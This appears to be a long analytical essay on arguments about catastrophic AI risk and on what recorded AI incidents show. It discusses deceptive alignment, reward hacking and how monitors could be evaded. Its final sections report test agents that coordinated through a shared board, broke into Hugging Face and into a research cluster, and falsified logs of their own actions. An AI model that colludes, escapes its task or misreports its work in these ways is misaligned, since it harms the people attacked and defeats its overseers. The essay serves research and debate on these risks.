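Yudkowsky takes the term *security mindset* from Schneier. It means the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, including through its designers' own assumptions. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia imagines ways to steal a password file and blocks each one. She might encrypt the file and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven keys. But an intruder who has learned to read the whole disk probably gets all seven at once.

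A programmer with security mindset tries not to assume that nobody can read the password file. She stores only a *hash* of each password, the output of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When somebody logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. She still hides the file, as a second line of defence.

His AI example is a system that might improve itself overnight with no one watching. When someone told him it was unlikely to improve that fast, he answered that the design shouldn't depend on anyone guessing the speed correctly. The system could measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked it. Similarly, an operator could approve each new capability before the system used it, instead of watching for trouble and hoping to press a button in time.

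This is good advice when an assumption is easy to remove. Programmers can remove the one about passwords because mathematicians have found functions that are hard to reverse. Nobody has an equivalent method for ensuring that an AI system has the right aims, so its makers still have to rely on assumptions that might be wrong. Security mindset helps them find those assumptions, but not estimate the probability that one will fail.

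### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's later MIRI essay, *AGI Ruin*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at least comparable to a person's. He argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Researchers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems because they survive those mistakes. With powerful enough systems, he writes, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

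He thinks people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, so he doesn't claim that the problem is impossible. He would also accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he says current methods are far from meeting even that standard.

He develops the case with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes the book's online supplement, which divides AI development into "Before", when AI systems aren't capable enough to kill everyone or resist correction, and "After", when they could kill everyone if they preferred to. Researchers have to do their work Before, but it has to hold After, in conditions they could never safely test.

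One response is to provoke dangerous behaviour early, in a laboratory, and learn to fix it there. *AGI Ruin* accepts that this helps, provided researchers foresee the problems, reproduce them realistically, and find solutions that still work on stronger systems. If a single failure is fatal and researchers have an independent 95% chance of handling each problem, they have an 86% chance of handling three problems but only a 36% chance of handling 20. Nobody knows how many such problems there are, which is one reason well-informed people can disagree so widely about the risk.

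A review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work on AI will destroy the world, consider the book the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. They remark that, given its title, a reader would expect it to be full of evidence.

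Nobody can supply direct evidence of an event that would leave no one to report it. But researchers can test parts of the argument by checking whether AI systems look for ways around their restrictions and whether they behave differently when given signs that no one is monitoring them. A defender of the argument who refused to count good results as evidence against it would be making the kind of claim that Herley calls unfalsifiable.

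### When a flaw's existence matters and when its frequency does

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky that once a misaligned AI system exists, it is no comfort that only a tiny fraction of the things it could do would be disastrous, although people often answer fears about AI this way. The system would choose its actions, so the number of harmless ones hardly matters. If ten clever people check its proposed actions for hidden tricks, Shlegeris expects the system to think of one they miss.

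His reasoning about training is different. Training, usually by a method called gradient descent, adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score on some task. Shlegeris discusses a claim about frequency by Hubinger and colleagues, that "there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment". A deceptively aligned system has other aims but behaves well during training to hide them. If half of the possible systems were aligned, Shlegeris says, people would have a 50% chance of surviving.

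The two stages combine as follows:

chance of harm = chance that training produces a misaligned system × chance that it gets past the checks

Suppose the first chance is 10%. The checks have ten gaps, and a misaligned system has an independent 50% chance of finding each one.

| Change | Training produces a misaligned system | It gets past the checks | Harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 99.9% | 10.0% |
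| Close five gaps | 10% | 96.9% | 9.7% |
| Close nine gaps | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| Halve the chance of misalignment | 5% | 99.9% | 5.0% |

In this example, halving the frequency of misaligned systems achieves as much as closing nine of the ten gaps. Someone who reasons about training as if it were an attacker will miss this, because she will think it pointless to make harmful systems rarer unless she can rule them out completely.

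Shlegeris also gives reasons for worst-case assumptions that don't involve a powerful enemy. One is to prevent many unlikely failures, a habit he calls "Murphyjitsu". He doubts that a terrorist will get a job labeling training data and poison the data, but thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 9.5%. Preventing half of them would cut that to 4.9%, so fixing only some of the problems still helps a lot. Ryan Greenblatt suggested another reason to him, the planning fallacy, which is people's general tendency to be too optimistic about their projects.

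Some researchers also design training methods on the assumption that they will have no interpretability tools, which show what happens inside a model. They expect to have such tools, but they want a method that works even if the tools fail.

Mary Phuong proposed sorting all these reasons by asking when people should believe that things will go badly and when they should concentrate on the cases where things do. Only an answer to the first question is a forecast. A critic who reads every pessimistic assumption in a research paper as a forecast will overestimate how pessimistic the field is. Researchers can also mistake an assumption for a forecast if they work for years on one grim scenario and come to believe it is the likely one.

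### Whether training is an adversary

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, objects to treating alignment as a branch of computer security. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that a security defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. An alignment technique that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time keeps that success rate, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat it. He calls such a technique very close to a full solution.

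Pope accepts that some people will attack an AI system after its release, as ChatGPT's users did when they tried to talk it into breaking its rules. But the model didn't itself steer ordinary conversations towards breaking them. He also accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argues that this possible future adversary can't interfere with the training that might produce it.

*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that a system can find where its designers' assumptions fail simply by learning. If a database has an easily discovered hole, some users will find it and get in without permission, even if they aren't working against the designer. Likewise, players learning a game may discover that the winning strategy isn't the epic battle its designers had in mind.

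An AI company could meet this problem when it trains a model to write software and rewards the model whenever its software passes a set of tests. A program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers will score as well as one that works. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it may reinforce cheating even though nothing in the process is trying to cheat. A flaw that doesn't improve the score isn't reinforced in this way and may stay unused, just as criminals may ignore a weakness in a bank's security if exploiting it gains them nothing.

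Pope is right that training isn't a search for ways to hurt people, but the random draw in Shlegeris's example is too optimistic a model of training. Training is biased towards mistakes in the scoring, and a company can't count on those mistakes being rare. The argument about pressure doesn't establish whether they lead to dangerous aims or just bad software.

Whether a 99% success rate is "very close to a full solution" also depends on what happens the other 1% of the time. That rate is excellent if failure means a rude chatbot, but if failure means extinction, a 1% risk is much higher than most people would accept. The risk could also grow as companies train more systems. If 100 systems each had a 1% chance of being misaligned and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one misaligned system would be 63%. If the failures always occurred together, the chance would stay at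 1%, but all 100 systems would be misaligned at once.

Pope doubts that anyone could make an AI that resists every possible manipulation, and he thinks it's unnecessary. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any human behave badly, but decent people try to avoid such situations. He would aim for AI systems that also try to avoid whatever might corrupt them. He also says that a parenting book based on security mindset would be terrible. This comparison supports his claim that good values don't require proofs. However, parents have years to correct a child, and the child could never overpower everyone else.

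Pope and Yudkowsky agree that the main design goal is to avoid creating a hostile intelligence in the first place. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* says that an AI that would hurt people if it could is the wrong AI to build. They disagree about how hard it is to build one that wouldn't. Pope's evidence came from the chatbots of early 2023, and the incidents of 2026 are a better test of whether it still holds for AI systems that act on their own.

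### Whether a doubter must produce the flaw

People in computer security expect anyone who reports a flaw to supply a *proof of concept*, a working demonstration of the attack. Some critics want people who warn about AI to meet the same standard. They point out that anybody can imagine flaws, and that the public remembers the few warnings that come true and forgets the rest.

The custom is useful for deciding what to fix first. In 2018, researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors, and demonstrated it exposing secret data. The industry hurried to fix it. Attacks using Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, were harder to carry out reliably and caused less alarm.

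Someone can doubt a claim of near-perfect safety without pointing to a particular flaw. Suppose a developer says that her software has only a 1 in 10 million chance of containing a critical flaw. A doubter thinks there is a 1% chance that her reasoning is mistaken, and that if it is, there is a 50% chance that the software has such a flaw. The chance of a flaw is then about 0.5%, or 50,000 times what she claimed. To support his doubt, he needs only a record of similar claims that turned out to be wrong, and the software industry's regular security updates provide a long one.

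When Firefox's developers find a crash that corrupts memory, they treat it as a security hole even if nobody has shown how to exploit it, because attackers have exploited many similar crashes. People who study AI alignment have a shorter record to draw on, without thousands of past disasters to show which odd behaviours are harmless. That makes it harder to tell which warnings deserve attention, but also harder to support claims of near-perfect safety.

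Waiting for a full demonstration can be a mistake when preparation takes a long time. Cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on codes that could withstand quantum computers, even though no demonstration had gone beyond factoring 15 into 3 and 5. Cryptographers had a mathematical reason to expect larger quantum computers to break existing codes. People who warn about AI catastrophe have less precise theories, so the comparison only partly supports their case.

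The reply about overconfidence also counts against confident predictions of catastrophe. *AGI Ruin* says that people are on course for an AI that kills everyone "with probability roughly 1". A sceptic can doubt a long argument for near-certainty without identifying the faulty step, on the grounds that people who reason about unfamiliar technology are often wrong. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would then be 5%, her estimate falls from about 100% to 81%. This is still extremely high, so she needs stronger objections to show that the danger is small.

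### Whether one failure is enough

The second premise is weakest when a system has to get through several defences. A company might restrict its AI's internet access, have another program monitor it, and require human approval for anything important. If these defences fail independently, the AI's chance of getting past all three can be far lower than its chance of getting past one.

Yudkowsky distrusts stacks of weak defences because their layers often share weaknesses. In MIRI's dialogue, someone who doesn't understand cryptography applies 20 home-made codes to a message, hoping at least one will hold, and an intern at the US National Security Agency breaks them all in an afternoon. He advises having one solid line of defence, with others behind it. In AI, a monitor that is a copy of the model it watches has an obvious shared weakness, because if training gave the model bad aims, it probably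 gave them to the monitor too.

A failure also has to go unnoticed for long enough. Suppose a takeover needs 30 separate steps, and people stop it for good if they notice any of them. With a 2% chance of discovery at each step, the AI completes all 30 about 55% of the time, but with a 10% chance, it does so only about 4% of the time. Better monitoring can therefore make a takeover much less likely even if it misses most individual steps.

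One reader of *My Objections* observed that if humans must get alignment right the first time, the AI must also get its attack right the first time. This weakens any scenario in which an AI acts as soon as it finds a gap, but the AI would have more control over the timing. Shlegeris expects a misaligned system would probably behave well until its makers connected it to the internet, which they would do anyway to make money from it.

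An AI that waits for a better chance of success also risks being replaced. *A non-review* considers an AI that has only a 10% chance of success now and expects more powerful AIs to come later. Suppose that if it waited, it would have a 5% chance of avoiding replacement, and would then have a 95% chance of success. Waiting gives it a 4.75% chance overall, so it does better to try now. Nine times out of ten, it fails and people get a warning. The post adds that such a warning wouldn't make later systems safe to test, because an AI that could win with 95% confidence would still be in a new situation.

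People might also be able to recover from a successful attack by an AI. *AGI Ruin* assumes that they couldn't. In its example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and obtains microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a very intelligent system could do, not as a prediction. Readers who doubt that such machines are possible, or that anyone could design them without many failed experiments, will think that recovery is more likely. An AI that shut down a power grid or stole a large sum would do terrible damage, but the survivors could still change how they built the next one.

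### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguishes situations that allow this kind of recovery from those that don't. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They can then judge an AI system by its average behaviour over a long period. If it starts to behave badly, they can collect new examples and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

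In the formal version, ρ is the most that any single decision could cost, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a perfectly aligned system, to roughly:

ρ × k × √T

Suppose the haulage firm uses an AI to plan routes. A bad decision costs at most $100, and retraining takes effect after ten decisions. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is about $100,000 over 10,000 decisions, or $10 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is about $1 million, or $1 per decision. The firm loses money while the system learns, but the average loss per decision falls.

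If one decision could destroy the firm, ρ would be $10 million. Over a million decisions, the formula would then give a limit of $100 billion, which is 10,000 times what the owners have to lose and so gives them no protection. Although average behaviour is a good basis for judging the route planner, it is a bad one for judging a system that could close the firm.

Christiano can't prove that neural networks, the kind of model behind today's AI, will meet the target, because the standard proof covers only a simpler class of problems, but he thinks they probably would. He suggests splitting alignment roughly into a low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, and working on the low-stakes problem because it is easier to define. A reader who returned to the post later thought existing techniques had more or less solved that problem. If so, most of the remaining danger comes from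 systems that could do something sudden and permanent.

Even slow change can be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. People could still lose control if they didn't understand what the AI systems were doing, because each piece would look harmless. No single decision would be critical, and nobody would know when to stop.

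### What good behaviour can show

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defends a version of the argument's conclusion that typical behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and they report its average performance. Safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something even when people try to make it, and they have to limit the worst result as well as the average. These requirements are separate, because a study could look for dangerous behaviour and still report only its average frequency.

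Navaie also warns that a model which passes a safety test may have passed by hiding its aims. Taken too far, this warning would make every result look like bad news. To see how much a pass can prove, suppose a hypothetical new model has a 70% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being misaligned and clumsy, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and deceptive. Safe models pass the test 95% of the time, clumsy ones 20% of the time, and deceptive ones always.

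| Type of model | Before the test | After a pass |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 70% | 82.6% |
| Misaligned, clumsy | 20% | 5.0% |
| Misaligned, deceptive | 10% | 12.4% |

When a model passes, the chance that it is misaligned drops from 30% to about 17%, but the chance that it is deceptive rises slightly. More tests of the same kind would never lower the chance of deception. Lowering it would take a test that deceptive models sometimes fail, perhaps one that examines the model's internal workings or one that the model can't distinguish from real use.

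Independent checks would help, but none of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample was very small, and Navaie coded it alone. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification runs from zero to 27.8%, so such checks may be more common than the sample suggests, though probably still in a minority of papers.

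The paper proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and requirements for evidence that get stricter as the possible harm gets worse. Navaie doesn't claim that following the code would prove a system safe. A general-purpose AI can receive effectively unlimited inputs, so no set of tests could cover them all. He mentions aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours only as an analogy, because alignment researchers have no comparable failure rates or stable conditions from which to calculate such a number.

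### Whether any reference class fits

If good behaviour proves little, decision makers need another way to estimate the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that decision makers don't have one. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction from AI. For asteroids, scientists can combine physics with data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often a large one will occur. They have no comparable theory for predicting how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

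That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously between people. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but few changed their minds. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while the lowest quarter of forecasters gave figures at least 100 times smaller.

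Past accuracy can't show whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a 1 in a million risk by a factor of at least 10,000. Yet if the two answered different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts under a common scoring method, the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and the number would fall to around 80,000, which is still more forecasts than anyone makes.

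In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor object to officials using a forecast that nobody can explain to justify a burdensome policy, such as restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. They don't object to forecasting as research. They do suspect that the published numbers are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study it.

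Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone in the debate makes forecasts anyway. A person who calls the risk negligible has made one too, in a form that is harder to check. Numbers can also expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted attack shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. The laws of probability limit how worried she may become after such an attack:

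P(catastrophe, given attack) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(attack) = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 1 in 10,000

If she knows that she would be far more alarmed than that, her current estimate must be too low. People can use probabilities this way without a reference class, and doing so can help them identify which events to watch for. It doesn't establish that any particular estimate is right, which an official would need to justify an expensive policy.

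Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to find reference classes anyway, meaning sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble. For each class, he worked out how often the events led, or would be expected to lead, to extinction. Four of the classes show how much that rate depends on which one is chosen.

| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
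|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Species lost after a more intelligent one arrived | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The 67% in the first row comes from large animals that died out soon after humans arrived. The figures for inventions are based on the fact that none has wiped out humanity. Under the standard prior Freitas-Groff uses, after n inventions without that outcome, the chance that the next one causes it is 0.5/(n + 1). With 81 earlier inventions, this gives 0.61%, his lowest figure. With seven, it gives 6.25%, close to his highest. Grouping the same inventions into a few broad categories can therefore raise the estimate about tenfold without any new evidence.

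Freitas-Groff combines all his reference classes in different ways and gets a chance of extinction from AGI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. He describes the work as rough and full of subjective judgements, and recommends it as a starting point for people to adjust. Critics of the method call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. Anyone who expects AI to treat humans as humans have treated other species should be much more worried than someone who compares AI with earlier inventions.

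He also estimated that AGI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources. Those figures are well above his estimates of the chance of extinction, so anyone who considers only extinction may overlook a more likely way for people to lose control of their future.

A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to set a budget, but it can still settle some decisions. A precaution that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10,000 is worth buying at almost any probability in that range. A precaution that costs 500 is worth buying only if the probability is above 5%, which is higher than the averages Freitas-Groff gets by combining all his reference classes but well within his range. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive policies. It doesn't support dismissing the risk altogether, because if nobody can justify a probability of 10%, nobody can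 justify zero either.

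## What recorded AI incidents show about frequency and severity

Nobody has a good reference class for advanced AI, but several organisations now collect cases in which existing AI systems did harm or nearly did. In 2026, those cases began to include AI systems that attacked real organisations when no person had told them to.

### What counts as an AI incident

The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes "harms or near harms" that AI systems cause in the real world. "Incident" has a wider meaning here than in computer security, because the event needn't compromise anybody's security. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also search the news for cases.

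The database gives each event one number, whatever its size. In November 2026, one new entry described a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. Another described a Taiwanese ring that, according to prosecutors, used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people. The ring started operating in 2022, so a case can enter the database years after the harm began.

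The highest incident number in mid-November was 1828. At about the same time, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 entries, ten times as many. Its software finds events in news stories, and its entries include hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. It lists Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard, and a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 office jobs as an incident. Anyone who quotes either total has to explain what it includes.

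The number of new cases also depends on how hard people look for them. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covers 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025. His later roundups cover 108 for the next three months, 109 for the three after that, and 148 for May to July 2026. But Atherton explains that many new entries describe older events, and that he had been searching Balkan news sources for cases the database had missed. Counts of entries by date added therefore partly reflect his searches.

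New laws can also raise the number of recorded incidents. In November 2026, Australia's prime minister announced an AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI system broke into a health department website in June. According to the OECD summary, companies will have to report incidents quickly. Australia's count will then probably rise, even if AI there is no more dangerous than before.

### From a count to a rate

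A count of recorded incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × chance of an incident per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose the haulage firm has an AI assistant that quotes prices to customers. In its first year, the assistant answers 10,000 customers and the firm finds 10 seriously wrong quotes. In its second year, it answers 45,000 customers and the firm finds 20. The count has doubled, but the rate has fallen from one in 1,000 to one in 2,250. If the firm caught every wrong quote in the first year but only half in the second, there were really 40 in the second year, and the true rate fell only to one in 1,125.

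The firm knows how many customers its assistant answered, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI as a whole. As a rough substitute, the OECD compares incidents with all AI news and notes that their share has fallen, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

### An attempt to measure incidents per use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of insurance for AI agents (AI systems that plan and act with little or no human supervision), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built an index of incidents and an index of usage. The incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index averages the number of people using two chatbots, the messages they send, the amount of text that AI models process, and business spending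 on those models, which has double weight. They set each series to 1 in 2023 where they had data for that year.

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio with one or two series removed at a time, and it still fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception used only the company figures, which have very little data for 2023.

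This test can't detect a fault common to most of the series. If the proportion of incidents recorded fell to a fifth of its 2023 level, that alone would produce the whole decline. Such a fall would be large, but Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting is the main bias in the database reports, because individual AI failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The company figures have a different problem. A company that improves its monitoring will ban more accounts, and a ban may mean that the company prevented the harm.

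Individual comparisons from the study show how much depends on the choice of series.

| Measure of incidents | Growth | Measure of use | Growth | Incidents per use at the end |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| AI Incident Database, 2023–25 | about 2× | Business spending on AI models | 25× | 9% of starting level |
| Lawsuits, 2023–25 | about 3× | Business spending on AI models | 25× | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures, 2024–25 | 5.1× | Daily messages to ChatGPT | 5.8× | 88% |

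The last row alone takes both measures from the same company, and it shows a fall of just 12% in a year. The actual improvement may be larger if detection also got better. Still, the dramatic declines in other rows come from dividing public reports and lawsuits, many of them about consumer products, by business spending.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three yearly figures can't establish a trend, and call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". Their analysis came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that insurers can cover AI, but they also publish the evidence against their own index.

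Even if incidents per use really fell by 80%, usage grew so fast that the total number of incidents nearly quadrupled. The fall therefore doesn't show that AI became less dangerous to society. If the chance of a catastrophe per use had also fallen by 80%, the yearly chance of one would have nearly quadrupled too.

### Larger losses per incident

The same study finds that the worst incidents are getting worse. Its first example is an Air Canada chatbot that in 2022 invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. By 2026, families were bringing a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which Trout and colleagues think could each settle for millions or tens of millions.

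The largest loss should grow with the number of incidents, even if each incident is no more dangerous. If AI losses had a tail exponent of 0.7, like the one found for stolen records, 3.8 times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss nearly seven times as big. The rise from a discounted air fare to tens of millions of dollars is far too big to be explained by the number of incidents alone.

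But these are chosen examples, and the largest sums are claims that courts haven't yet accepted. The sequence also starts with chatbots, which leaves out earlier deaths caused by AI, such as that of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car in 2018. The examples are reasonable evidence that language models now do more consequential work and that their mistakes cost more as a result, but nobody could use them to calculate the chance of a loss a thousand times larger.

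An insurer also has to consider the risk of many losses occurring at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at the same time. They note that employees can also be tricked, but that no single update changes how all of them think on the same day.

### The Hugging Face breach

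In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their capabilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and that OpenAI meant each one to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

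The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they attacked to find out how a program would mark their answers. They misunderstood the marking, so the attack did not improve their scores. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported a different motive until the investigators published their account. An incident database that relies on early news reports can easily record the wrong cause.

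Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had transcripts from about 1,300 agents, far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it is a new problem for anyone compiling statistics from such records.

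### Why copies are not independent trials

If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers were about 2% of them. The breach was a correlated failure, like NotPetya, so this percentage doesn't mean that each agent independently had a 2% chance of attacking somebody.

The agents' behaviour had several shared causes. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were mostly copies of one unreleased model, so they tended to react to an impossible task in similar ways. They also influenced one another once in contact. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received assignments from a single organiser, directly or through other agents. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the board had joined the attack.

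The correlation was only partial, since most of the agents OpenAI launched never took part in the board, and some that did got in each other's way. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a different OpenAI model, also took part, so using a second model from the same company didn't prevent the problem.

Testing can miss failures that happen together. In an invented example, a company runs 10,000 copies of a model every day. On 99 days out of 100 none misbehaves, but on the other day 700 do because they have made contact with each other. That averages seven failures a day, or 0.07% of runs. A tester who watches one ordinary day sees 10,000 clean runs and, if she treats them as independent, puts the failure rate below 0.03%. But she has observed only one clean day, so she has learned very little about the day when 700 fail.

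Statisticians allow for this by calculating an *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two. If ρ is 0.05, 1,000 runs give about as much information as 20 independent ones. Adding more runs hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. The tester would learn more by varying the tasks, environments and models.

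Correlation also affects severity. Security staff who could deal with seven stray agents a day might be overwhelmed by 700 at once, particularly if the agents share what they learn. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The Hugging Face breach counts as one event when estimating how often such attacks happen, but an estimate of the damage has to allow for 700 agents working together.

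### Ten runs out of 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident later that month. It ran a cyber-security test 122 times across several models and found that in ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the most serious incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

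Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The institute had given the agents internet access, switched off the filters that block misuse, and set them a hacking task, so the figure does not estimate the chance that an AI agent in ordinary use will attack somebody. A company's customer-service agent, for example, has a different task and usually more safeguards. The figure also depends on which models the institute tested and how often. Suppose, for illustration, that one model misbehaved in nine of its 18 runs and the others in one of their 104. If the institute had run the first model twice as often, and every model had misbehaved at the same rate as before, the overall figure would have been 13.6%.

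To get from the test to a deployment rate, an analyst would need at least two more numbers:

deployment rate ≈ rate in the test × share of uses that resemble the test × share of attempts that safeguards miss

If one use in 10,000 resembled the test and safeguards missed one attempt in 100, the rate would be about one in 12 million. A billion uses a year would still produce about 80 such actions. Both inputs are guesses, and a tenfold change in either would change the result tenfold.

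The 8.2% is more informative about other laboratories that test models in the same way. OpenAI's July tests also used reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the protections on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the risk was concentrated inside the organisations that run the most capable models with the fewest restrictions. Confirming OpenAI's claim was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation.

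### Learning from incidents

An optimist can point out that people discovered these incidents and recovered from them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day. It then restricted access to the model, delayed some training and began isolating its tests more strictly. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Security managers learn from ordinary breaches in much the same way.

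The learning was slower than those dates suggest. OpenAI missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. In early July, security staff wiped the board while repairing the system, without knowing its significance, and agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. AISI's hour also starts at discovery, although the agents acted between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced its own incident.

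One laboratory may not learn from another's incidents. In late October, three months after the July incidents, agents in tests run by a firm called Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory said the agents used publicly available models. The case is number 1828 in the AI Incident Database.

### Behaviour the earlier record did not contain

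A pessimist can reply that in June 2026, a forecaster relying on past incidents would have found no case of hundreds of separately launched agents organising an attack. The breach also supports the worry that training can reinforce cheating even when nothing in the process is hostile. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the breach, and that training then reinforced it.

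This is good evidence that capable agents will sometimes search for ways around their restrictions, but weaker evidence that they want power. The agents were trying to pass a test, and some of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents. They may be right, but people could survive a repeat of this one.

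*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that allow eventual recovery and existential ones, which don't. Every recorded AI incident is far smaller than either. The record can't show how often a contained attack would turn into an irreversible one, because that has never happened.

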